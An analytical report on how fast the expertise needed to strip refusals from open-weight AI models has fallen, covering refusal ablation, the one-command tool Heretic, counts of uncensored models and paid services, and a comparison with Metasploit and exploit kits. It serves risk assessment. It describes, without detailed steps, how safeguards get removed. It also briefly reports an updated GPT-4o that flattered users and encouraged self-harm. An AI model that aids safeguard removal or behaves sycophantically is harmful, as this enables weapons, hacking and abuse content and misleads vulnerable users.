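# How long expertise barriers delay the misuse of modified open-weight AI models

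## What does it take to change an open-weight model, and who can do it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and alter. The weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A person with the right skill can undo that training in a downloaded copy. Most people lack the skill, which for a while keeps some would-be misusers from getting a model that answers everything. The length of this delay matters to evaluators, who have to estimate how much harm a model could do after release, and to the developers and governments who decide whether it should be released.

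A closed-weight model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users of ChatGPT or Claude send text to such a model and get text back, but never have the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Most of what journalists call "open source" AI falls in between, with the developer publishing the weights but keeping the training data and code private. The weights are enough to run the model or change it. They also allow a good deal of useful work. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company, and researchers can study the model's internals.

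### What a developer loses on release

Safety training is the late stage of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, shows the usual order. OpenAI first trained the models on trillions of word fragments of science, code and general knowledge. Only afterwards did it teach them to reason step by step, to use tools and to refuse. By the time refusals arrive, a model has already absorbed most of what it will ever know. Safety training changes whether the model answers and mostly leaves alone what it could have answered. (OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the text beforehand, which is a different sort of protection.)

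The company behind a closed model can back up the model's refusals by screening requests and answers with separate filters, keeping logs and banning accounts, because every request passes through its servers. It can also see who is using the model and for what, as Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Once the weights are public, the developer can't enforce any of this. Developers sometimes ship filters alongside an open-weight model, but users can switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) still rates such filters as useful against unsophisticated users, who may not bother to disable them.

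A developer that finds a problem in an open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI handled a problem with a closed model, GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old one. Hosting sites can also take down a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant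 barrier to many casual malicious users, though this does not remove copies on private disks or other sites.

### How refusals come off

Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, changes a model's weights so that the model stops refusing requests, without retraining it. Further training can have the same effect. A modified model, often called "uncensored", is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed by any method.

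*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the finding behind refusal ablation on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and reported minimal effect on the models' other abilities. The second result matters as much as the first. If removing refusals also badly damaged a model, few people would want the modified version, and that would limit misuse.

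There is little doubt that modification works on current models. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the AI security group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this more laborious. Even ordinary, well-meant customisation can weaken refusals by accident, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

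Open-weight models will carry out some requests without being modified. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards hardly hindered the UK AI Security Institute when it tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. One model occasionally refused, but the testers got around its refusals with little effort.

### Two skills that are easy to confuse

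The expertise barrier is the share of would-be misusers who are held back because they lack a needed skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip safeguards from a model. This share excludes people without the incentive. If 100 people want to misuse a model and 90 of them lack the skill to make it cooperate, the barrier is 90 percent, regardless of how many ordinary users the model has.

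Doing harm with a model's answers may take more than a model that does not refuse. It may also require laboratory technique, criminal contacts, money, patience or the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Refusal ablation makes a model more compliant, but it does not give the person who downloads it any of these.

Public argument often fails to distinguish getting a modified model from being able to cause harm with it. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that computers have separated skill from ability. His example is the "script kiddie", a novice who attacks computers with other people's programs without understanding the programs or the targets. He expects models without guardrails to spread the same way. The comparison fits how the models will spread, but it is weaker for how they will be used, because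 a finished attack script carries out the attack, while a model that only gives advice leaves the user to act on it.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied offenders' behaviour in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had, and those who did benefit were mostly already skilled. Newcomers also valued the company and status that come with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot does not supply. Some obstacles are unrelated to knowledge. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang's affiliate programme is getting accepted, and that one gang, LockBit, asked applicants for a deposit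 of one bitcoin.

Schneier's answer to some of this is that models increasingly carry out attacks themselves. He may well be right about hacking. In April 2026, a month after the forum study appeared, the UK AI Security Institute tested two closed models and recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since its testing began. Where a model can act on its own, users need less of the second skill as well as the first. In biology, the gap between advice and action looks wider. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in how many novices completed a real laboratory workflow.

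### Five stages from finding to service

Obtaining a model that does not refuse requests takes less skill as techniques for removing refusals spread. Schneier has described this process more than once, including in Fortune (2015), as secret government programs turning into doctoral theses and then into hacker tools. For open-weight models, it helps to divide the process into more stages.

| Stage | Who can now obtain a model that does not refuse | What they still need |
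|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Specialists who can turn a research paper into working code | Programming, knowledge of model internals, hardware |
| Reusable code | Programmers who can adapt someone else's code | Some programming, hardware |
| One-command tool | Anyone at ease with typing a command | Hardware |
| Ready-made modified copy | Anyone who can download a file and install an application | A computer that can run the model |
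| Hosted service | Anyone who can use a website | A web browser, sometimes a small payment |

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, documents most of this range. It reports that removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of how language models function internally until late 2025, when a new program reduced the job to a single command. Other people compress the modified models to run on ordinary computers or build them into applications, including chatbots in messaging apps that people with no technical background can use. A few companies sell access and charge by the amount of text.

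The hardware barrier is falling more slowly than the programming barrier. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one needs a specialised processor with 80 gigabytes, and it is far from the largest open-weight model. Tse and colleagues argue that running and retraining a frontier model takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which helped produce their framework, releases large open-weight models and so has a stake in that conclusion, but the point about hardware holds for people using their own equipment. Customers of a hosted service can avoid the hardware barrier by renting a few minutes on the operator's machines.

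Hosting, however, puts an operator back between the misuser and the model. The operator can log requests and close accounts, and police can serve it with a warrant. A cautious offender might therefore prefer to run a weaker model on a private laptop.

The stages are ordered by the skill they demand, which is not necessarily the order in which they happened. Specialists were already publishing modified copies in early 2024, long before the one-command tool existed. 10a Labs found that applications built on modified models began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the tool, as ready-to-run copies became easier to install. The tool let more people make modified models, but people who only wanted to use one already had the easier option of installing a ready-to-run copy.

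### Why one expert is enough

Modifying a model produces a file, and a copy of that file works as well as the original, so one person's skill can enable others. Schneier made the same observation about computer attacks in a talk reported under the title *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, saying that an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person to use it. Tse and colleagues sort potential users of models into four tiers, from ordinary users up to actors with resources like a developer's own. They note that ordinary users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves if someone in a higher tier does so and publishes the modified model.

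The expertise barrier weakens as more people become able to modify a model, because only one of them has to publish the result. Suppose that 1,000 people can modify a new model and that each, independently, has a 1 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that nobody publishes is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If only ten people could do it, that chance would be about 90 percent. These figures are invented, and real decisions to publish are not independent, but they show why a technique may stay contained while only a handful of specialists understand it and almost certainly will not once a thousand people do. Publishers need not intend harm, since they include hobbyists and companies with a product to sell.

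Taking down the original upload of a modified model does not restore the expertise barrier. 10a Labs found that other accounts had repackaged each modified model 2.4 times on average, and that the makers and the repackagers were mostly different people. An AI classifier sorted the models and no human checked its work, so the exact figure is uncertain. The general pattern is more reliable, including the finding that three accounts had produced about half of the repackaged copies. Hosting sites that wanted to slow the spread would therefore have fewer accounts to target among the repackagers than among the makers.

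### Two delays

*Method delay* is the time from a technique's publication to the release of a tool that a non-expert can run. If researchers publish a technique on 1 March and someone releases a program on 1 September that applies it without requiring any knowledge of machine learning, the method delay is six months. *Model delay* is the time from a model's release to the first modified copy that others can download. If a company releases a model on Monday and the first modified copy is available to download on Wednesday, the model delay is two days.

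Method delay occurs once for each technique, while model delay occurs with every release. A long method delay therefore protects only the models released while it lasts. After that, a tool already exists, and a new model can have a long model delay only if something about the model stops the tool from working. Method delay can also overstate protection, since an expert may publish a modified copy before anyone has written an easy tool.

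Model delay can be very short. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times he had stripped the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. This is his own account, and it covers only the removal, whereas the model delay would last until other people could download the modified model.

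## How quickly did refusal removal become a push-button tool?

Refusal ablation took about 17 months to go from a published method to a widely used push-button tool. Arditi and colleagues published the paper behind the technique in June 2024, and in November 2025 people began publishing large numbers of models made with Heretic, a free program that removes a model's refusals with a single command. By then, ready-made models modified with an older method had been spreading for more than two years.

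### From retraining to a monthly subscription

In the older method, a hobbyist trained an open-weight model further on examples that contained no refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of steady growth in models without working safeguards to April 2023. People uploaded 42 new ones that month to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and 872 in March 2025. Most of the models in the study were compressed copies of existing ones, so these figures show how fast modified models spread but are weak evidence of how many people could make one.

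Further training was fairly cheap, but it required suitable training data and some programming. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

Arditi and colleagues described the finding behind refusal ablation in an online post in late April 2024, then in a paper in mid-June. Reusable code was circulating before the paper came out, since Lin and colleagues cite a public tutorial dated 4 June 2024. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had identified 548 models made by refusal ablation. The makers of 180 of these named the code they used, but they listed only six scripts in total, so most of them relied on code that a few programmers had written.

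The one-command tool, Heretic, is harder to date. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 21 September 2025 and had one bookmark at the end of that month, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. 10a Labs puts the change in November, because it found no models made with Heretic in October and 132 the month after. The first trace of the tool came 15 months after the paper, and its first wide use came 17 months after. Both intervals are about two months longer if counted from the April post.

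| Date | What became available | Distance from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Growing numbers of models modified by further training | 14 months before |
| Late April 2024 | First post on the finding behind refusal ablation | About 2 months before |
| 4 June 2024 | Public tutorial | About 2 weeks before |
| Mid-June 2024 | The paper | |
| Mid-2025 | Start of the surge in applications built on modified models | About 12 months after |
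| 21 September 2025 | Heretic's page on GitHub | 15 months after |
| November 2025 | First models made with Heretic | 17 months after |
| September 2026 | Press report of a $20-a-month service offering models with refusals removed | 27 months after |

A tutorial that other programmers could follow appeared about five weeks after the post, and a tool that non-programmers could use appeared about 17 months after the tutorial. No technical obstacle obviously explains the second delay. A more likely reason is that few people needed such a tool, because anyone who just wanted a modified model could download one.

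*Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, a March 2026 commentary for security managers, says that earlier users of refusal ablation often had to experiment by hand and check the results themselves. The program Heretic automates the experimenting. The commentary describes this as a change from "researcher with time" to "user with a capable workstation".

In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He exaggerates the expertise once needed, because hobbyists had been working from public tutorials since mid-2024. Whether a $400 laptop is enough depends on the model. About 41 percent of the entries in 10a Labs' data are models with 3 to 8 billion parameters,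 a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

Hadley wrote in July 2026, however, that refusal removal at frontier scale was still uncertain and in many cases made the model worse. That limit may be weakening. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found modified copies of several recent Chinese models online in November 2026, including GLM-5.3. Anthropic had reported in September that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed. But that compliance does not show whether the model's answers were still good, which was also part of Hadley's point.

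### What 10a Labs counted

The most detailed evidence on what Heretic changed comes from 10a Labs' survey, published in September 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidates by searching Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything 15 prolific makers had published. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, discarded 30 percent as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 of the rest as original modified models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The remaining 725 were blends of several models or harmful training datasets. The data run from January 2024 to early March 2026, covering 22 months before Heretic came into use and about four and a half months after.

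Makers published about 89 original modified models a month in the earlier period and about 338 a month in the later one. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. About half of the people who used Heretic published more than one model, compared with 25 to 31 percent of those who relied on further training. One account used Heretic to modify models from 72 families in 79 days.

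Supply grew fourfold, but use may not have grown as much. Many of the models people made with Heretic may have had few users besides their makers. The number of compressed copies per original gives some idea of demand, and it varied widely around an average of 2.4. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9, and some originals presumably had no copies.

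### How much of the increase was the tool's doing?

The timing is good evidence of a large effect. Heretic accounted for no models in October, 55.5 percent of all new originals in November, and about 54 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A general rise in interest is unlikely to have caused such a sudden switch to one program.

Other methods also contributed to the increase, though. If Heretic's share was about 54 percent throughout the later period, it accounts for roughly 180 of the 338 models a month, leaving about 155 made by other means, compared with 89 before. By this rough estimate, Heretic accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The true figure could be higher, since 21 percent of all the originals had no information about how they were modified, and another 17 percent were described as using refusal ablation but with no tool specified. It could also be lower, because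 some of Heretic's users would otherwise have used the older scripts. And 89 is an average over nearly two years of growth, so the rate just before Heretic was probably higher.

A larger supply of open-weight models would also increase the number of modified ones. Sokhansanj, whose data end in September 2025, found that jumps in the number of modified models tended to follow major releases of new open-weight models. He also saw growth slowing by August 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new releases. 10a Labs found that the choice of starting models had widened considerably, with Chinese models rising from 1 percent of new uploads in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. New releases could well explain the growth in models made by other means, but they cannot explain why more than half of all makers' output came from a program that nobody had been using a month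 earlier.

10a Labs also credits Heretic with expanding the number of makers from 640 to 1,055, but its own averages suggest that Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, so about 180 models a month for four and a half months implies around 180 users. Even if all of them were new, they would make up fewer than half of the 415 additional makers. Missing labels could explain part of the gap, but many newcomers seem to have used other methods.

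Another weakness is that 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 sorted models incorrectly. Lin and colleagues did test their own classifier against labelled examples, then questioned 84 of the models it had picked out, all of which turned out to be uncensored. Still, a classifier with a steady error rate would not create a jump in one particular month. Deleted models are more likely to distort the results. A survey made in 2026 misses any model that disappeared from the site beforehand, and older models have had more time to disappear, so the survey probably undercounts the earlier months.

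### Applications took off before the tool

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use or recommend modified models, and found 1,643. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic had produced any models.

10a Labs links the surge to easier distribution. Around that time, a popular program for downloading and running models on a home computer was maturing. It has its own catalogue, and a developer can add a model from it to an application with one command. The instructions for about 43 percent of the applications mention this program, while 14 percent mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. A single family of modified models is used in 30 percent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in the catalogue. Developers apparently chose a model that was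 easy to install and had little interest in the thousands of others.

This is the study's most telling result, because it suggests that installing a model had held back more people than modifying one. Heretic made it easier to modify a model, but a few hundred people were already doing that for everyone else. Every user has to run the modified model, and the home program made that easier. Anyone watching for a one-command removal tool as the sign that the barrier was falling would have noticed several months late.

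The evidence for this reading is weaker than the evidence about Heretic. 10a Labs shows that the surge came as the home program matured, but other things were changing in 2025 too. AI coding assistants, for example, were making every kind of application quicker to write. The study does not include a comparison with applications built on ordinary open-weight models, so it cannot show how much of the surge was specific to modified ones. Its monthly figures for applications also stop in late 2025, too early to show whether Heretic set off a second surge.

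Sokhansanj's download figures also give some reason to doubt that compressed copies are what made modified models usable at home. Repositories (the pages from which people download a model) visibly labelled as compressed made up 47.5 percent of his sample but only 10.1 percent of its downloads. The 10.1 percent is probably too low, however. Sokhansanj attributes 21.5 percent of all downloads to a single account, which 10a Labs lists as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Hugging Face's numbers would also exclude downloads from the home program's own catalogue.

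The purpose of the applications is also uncertain. GPT-5 classed 411 of the 1,643, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, and there was no category for harmless applications. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications, document processors 16 percent, and cybersecurity tools, which both defenders and attackers use, another 16 percent. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

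Lin and colleagues had searched GitHub for the same kind of application a year earlier. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing the candidates and agreed on 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these, or 6 percent, malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling, and considered most of the rest benign. The results differ partly because Lin and colleagues searched for the names of models, while 10a Labs also searched for types of application, which would turn up more hacking tools. The studies also used different definitions. The 25 percent is best read as an upper range for intent and does not measure use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 bookmarks in total, an average of seven each, so most had probably reached very few people.

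### How many modified models are there?

Published totals range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000, and they do not rise steadily with time, because each source counted something different.

| Source | Count | Date | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Text models without working safeguards, including compressed copies and models that nobody had taught to refuse |
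| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models whose names, tags or descriptions contain terms associated with removing safeguards, or with role-play |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and harmful datasets published since January 2024 |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models altered by refusal ablation |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models whose tags say that their safeguards are gone |

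Lin and colleagues' total of 11,598 is the easiest to misread. Besides searching for labels, they mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets descended from one another, and used a program to infer from a model's relatives whether it was likely to have safeguards. The total therefore includes models whose makers did not disclose what they had done, but also models that had no refusals to remove. The study's most striking figure, nearly 20 million downloads for one model, is for an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral that never had safeguards. Almost three quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies. Without them, about 2,900 remain, which is much closer to the number of originals that 10a Labs found.

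Sokhansanj's search terms were also broad, and a model tuned for role-play may still refuse harmful requests. The downloads he counted total 43.1 million, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither figure is the number of users, because people often download a model again when they run it on a new machine.

In the most recent count, from July 2026, Stokel-Walker found more than 6,500 models. This is lower than the 2025 totals because it relies on labels, and nothing suggests that modified models have become scarcer. NPR's figures come closest to a like-for-like comparison over time, with about 600 models made by refusal ablation in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Refusal ablation has also overtaken the earlier method, training on uncensored data. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 models to that method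 and 548 to refusal ablation. By May 2026, ablated models outnumbered those made by all other methods, according to research that NPR cites from a US counterterrorism consortium.

Modified models may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 50 unsafe requests and found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for five unmodified models. (10a Labs cites 74.1 percent for the modified models, from an earlier draft.) Lin and colleagues used different requests and found that uncensored models complied with 69 percent and the others with 23 percent. Someone who downloads a modified model at random can therefore expect it to refuse a fifth to a third of such requests, which is hardly a serious obstacle if they can download another.

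### Paid services and criminal customers

Hosted services were the last of the five stages to arrive, at least on a narrow definition. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reported the September 2026 launch of a subscription to open-weight models with their refusals removed, ten months after Heretic came into use. But another company, described by 10a Labs, was already charging for such models. It sells access to several, including one made with Heretic, at prices starting from $0.20 per million word fragments of input. It had also commissioned its own modified model from a well-known maker. Other people then made 73 further copies of that model, so a commercial product ended up circulating freely alongside the hobbyists' work.

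Specialised services go back further. By mid-2025, Lin and colleagues had found 52 websites running on uncensored models, about 70 percent of which charged for access through subscriptions or credits. The most common offering was sexual role-play, found on 37 sites, and some of it simulated the abuse of children. Ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month. Its customers had been discussing their payments since September 2023, but the modified models that Lin and colleagues linked to the service are from 2024, so it is unclear what the first customers were using.

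General-purpose services were slower to appear. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace that resells access to hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529. Before 2026, then, people who wanted erotic fiction could pay for it on a website, but those who wanted a general assistant without refusals had fewer hosted options and more reason to run a model at home.

In 2023, sellers on underground forums were advertising chatbots such as WormGPT to criminals. They said these ran on GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model that needed no refusal removal because nobody had trained it to refuse. Even so, Lin and colleagues found little discussion of uncensored models among criminals. Only 32 of 16,106 listings from three underground forums were about them. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the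 paid chatbots, and some supplied the code.

Those 12 listings show how a would-be offender can get past the expertise barrier without learning much. Heretic has since shortened the advice such a person needs. NPR reports that a cybercrime forum user asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic.

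## How long did software exploits take to become packaged tools?

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to run a program the attacker chooses on someone else's computer. In the early 2000s, writing an exploit took specialist skill, and getting someone else's to run was often nearly as hard. Metasploit, a free tool for security testers, and exploit kits, which criminals sold and later rented to each other, came to do most of that work for their users. The time new exploits took to reach these tools varied widely. Metasploit's developers sometimes added an exploit within hours of its publication. In one Russian criminal market, exploits that first appeared in a kit did so a median of 294 days after the flaw became public.

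### From one developer to 1,000 exploits

In 2003 HD Moore worked for a small security firm whose penetration testers (people hired to break into a client's network and report how they did it) relied on exploits collected from the internet. In *Metasploit and Money*, written as hdm (2010), he recalls spending six months finding out why these exploits so often failed. An exploit typically has to direct the flawed program to a particular address in memory to run the attacker's code. Exploit authors wrote in the address that worked on their test machine, but it could be wrong for another version of the software. They seldom recorded how much space the attacker's code could take up or which characters the program would reject, and the code they supplied was often obsolete. Changing an exploit required a test machine and enough knowledge to redo part of the author's work.

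Moore's tool separated the exploit, which gets the attacker in, from the payload, the code that runs afterwards. Version 2.0 had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. If every payload had worked with every exploit, a user could have chosen among 513 attacks without writing any code. An expert dealt with addresses, space limits and forbidden characters once, so users didn't have to. Users still had to find a machine with the right flaw and know what to do once inside.

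Metasploit was easy to use because experts put work into each exploit. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and most people who didn't ignore it told Moore that it was a terrible idea or badly made. One of the harshest critics, known as spoonm, became the second developer. The developers rewrote all 19 exploits from scratch for version 2.0, released in April 2004, but experienced exploit writers overlooked this and dismissed it as a toy for script kiddies. The core team also rewrote large parts of what outsiders contributed, letting them keep the credit, until they could meet the standard themselves.

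Metasploit 3.0, another complete rewrite, took 18 months. In October 2009 the security company Rapid7 bought the project and began paying people to work on it full time. Over the following year, according to an interview in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, the number of users grew fivefold and the number of exploits nearly doubled. The exploit totals for each major release in Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) show how the pace picked up.

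| Date | Version | Exploits | New exploits a week since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 1.0 | 11 | |
| April 2004 | 2.0 | 18 (19 by Moore's count) | 0.3 |
| March 2007 | 3.0 | 177 | 1.0 |
| August 2011 | 4.0 | 716 | 2.4 |
| December 2012 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 4.0 |

Paid staff explain only part of this, since Rapid7 says outsiders wrote more than half of the exploits. By late 2012, Moore was reporting about 65,000 installer downloads in a typical month.

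In 2011 the security specialist Joshua Corman coined "HD Moore's Law", a play on Moore's Law, which *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) quotes as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". A casual attacker can run a tool but could not have written it. Many security professionals took the law as practical advice. Mike Rothman, an analyst at Securosis, said that a company unable to withstand a simple Metasploit attack would struggle against a real one. The law also claims that casual attackers gain power as fast as Metasploit grows, which can be partly checked against the evidence on attacks.

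### The defenders' case

Moore built Metasploit for defenders and thought giving it to everyone helped them. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, from late 2012, sets out his argument and several replies. He said the tool let organisations measure their own risk, and that nearly every recent exploit for browsers and their plug-ins had appeared in real attacks before his team made a clean version. David Litchfield, a researcher who looked for software flaws, added that criminals would write their own tools anyway, so without Metasploit only defenders would lack them. Another reason for releasing exploits was that software companies in the early 2000s often played down or denied the flaws researchers reported, and a working exploit made a flaw hard to deny.

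Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security accepted that an organisation could reduce its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but argued that everyone's combined risk still went up because attackers could use a new exploit before most organisations had time to patch. That summer, for example, Metasploit included an exploit for a serious flaw in Java before Oracle, which owns Java, had released a fix. Litchfield was also uneasy. The SQL Slammer worm, which hit 75,000 systems in 2003, was largely based on demonstration code that he had presented at a conference, and he said the worm changed how he thought about disclosure.

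Moore's point about real attacks answers only part of the objection. Metasploit gave nothing new to criminals who were already using an exploit. But it also gave the exploit to everyone else who had been unable to write one, and Corman's law is about those people.

Defenders' claim that publishing exploit code prompts people to fix flaws sooner can be partly tested. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2021 report with analysis by the Cyentia Institute, tested it for code published before a patch existed, using data on almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and records from nearly 500 organisations. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies also took longer to produce the signatures that detect attacks, and the attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. This is fairly strong evidence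 against publishing before a patch, but much weaker evidence against publishing afterwards, and it is not evidence about the value of being able to test one's own network.

### Kits for sale, then for rent

An exploit kit is a package that runs exploits against visitors to a web page, so its user doesn't need to know how to write them. WebAttacker, an early example, was on sale in 2006 for about $15, and MPack appeared the same year. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how an attack with a kit worked. A victim visits a web page that the attacker has set up or broken into, and the page redirects the browser through a chain of other pages to the server that holds the kit. The kit identifies the browser, its plug-ins and the operating system, picks a matching exploit and, if the exploit works, installs the malware the customer has chosen. In later years,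 this was often ransomware.

Customers of exploit kits only had to supply the malware and the visitors, and they could buy the visitors. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the traffic to Blackhole, the leading kit of the time. Other services handled the whole infection, so the customer only had to provide a program and pay.

Kits took about four years to go from a cheap download to a rented service. They were first sold like ordinary software. The Phoenix kit cost $400 for use on one web domain in November 2009 and $2,200 by the time Grier and colleagues wrote, and buyers had to run it on their own web server. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, could also be rented on a server with the kit already installed. Prices ran from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and the seller handled the hosting, domain names and updates.

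Grier and colleagues analysed 77,000 malicious web addresses, most of them flagged by Google's warning system for dangerous sites, and traced 29 percent to Blackhole. A handful of kits together distributed at least 32 families of malware. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected between 9 and 14 percent of visitors, although a few screenshots are weak evidence for an average.

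The 29 percent is a share of addresses, not of victims or criminals. Half of the domains hosting exploits lasted no more than two and a half hours, so operators had to keep replacing them, and a kit whose operators changed domains often would account for a larger share of addresses than of infections. Still, the figure shows how concentrated the work had become, with a few people writing or collecting exploits and many customers using them without having to understand them.

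### Inside a Russian exploit market

The best evidence on how long exploits took to reach criminal customers comes from *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017). Allodi spent about six months building a credible false identity to get into a Russian-language market. In its records from July 2010 to April 2017, he found 89 exploits for 57 flaws, on sale in 38 packages: 26 standalone products, six kits and six malware packages with an exploit built in.

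For each exploit that was new to the market, Allodi counted the days from the flaw's entry in the US government's public database to the exploit's appearance on the market. The 29 that first appeared as standalone products took a median of 75 days, and a quarter of them took 40 days or less. The 25 that first appeared in kits took a median of 294 days. The times ranged from 1 to 934 days for standalone exploits and from 1 to 1,745 days for those in kits.

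The 219-day difference between the two medians doesn't measure how long it takes to put an exploit into a kit, because the two groups contain different exploits. Allodi suggests that kit makers may pick the most reliable standalone exploits, but he found that most exploits that reappeared did so in the same type of product. Many of the kit exploits arrived in 2011, the first big year for kits, when makers had years of older flaws to choose from. This may also have lengthened the delay for kits.

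The samples are small, too. The 25 kit exploits came from only six kits, so one seller's habits could move the median by months. The market's administrators also banned the sale of things people could get for free, which kept out some of the quickest exploits. They stopped one seller from charging $3,000 for a Windows exploit because demonstration code was already public.

The delay before exploits went on sale shrank by about 30 percent each year, which would halve it in roughly two years. Some of this drop may come from a change in the mix of products. The number of standalone products grew while the number of kits stayed level, and standalone exploits tended to be newer, so the average delay would have fallen even if neither type of seller had sped up.

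Packaging made exploits much cheaper to use. The median kit contained seven exploits and cost $400 to rent for between a week and a month, while the median standalone package contained one and cost $3,000. Kit prices also fell over the period, while the price of malware packages rose. The fall in kit prices is based on at most six kits, one of which Allodi excluded as an outlier. He takes it as a sign that attacks were becoming easier for ordinary customers to buy, but it could also mean that kits were becoming less useful.

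In October 2013, Russian police arrested the developer of Blackhole, the leading exploit kit. The arrest did not end the trade, since another kit, RIG, was still adding exploits in 2016. Changes to browsers probably did the trade more lasting damage. Of the 41 exploits that Allodi found in kits, 27 were for Flash, Acrobat or Java, which browsers ran as plug-ins. In 2013 the major browsers introduced features that blocked plug-ins, and Oracle tightened Java's default security settings. The number of new Java exploits on the market then fell sharply.

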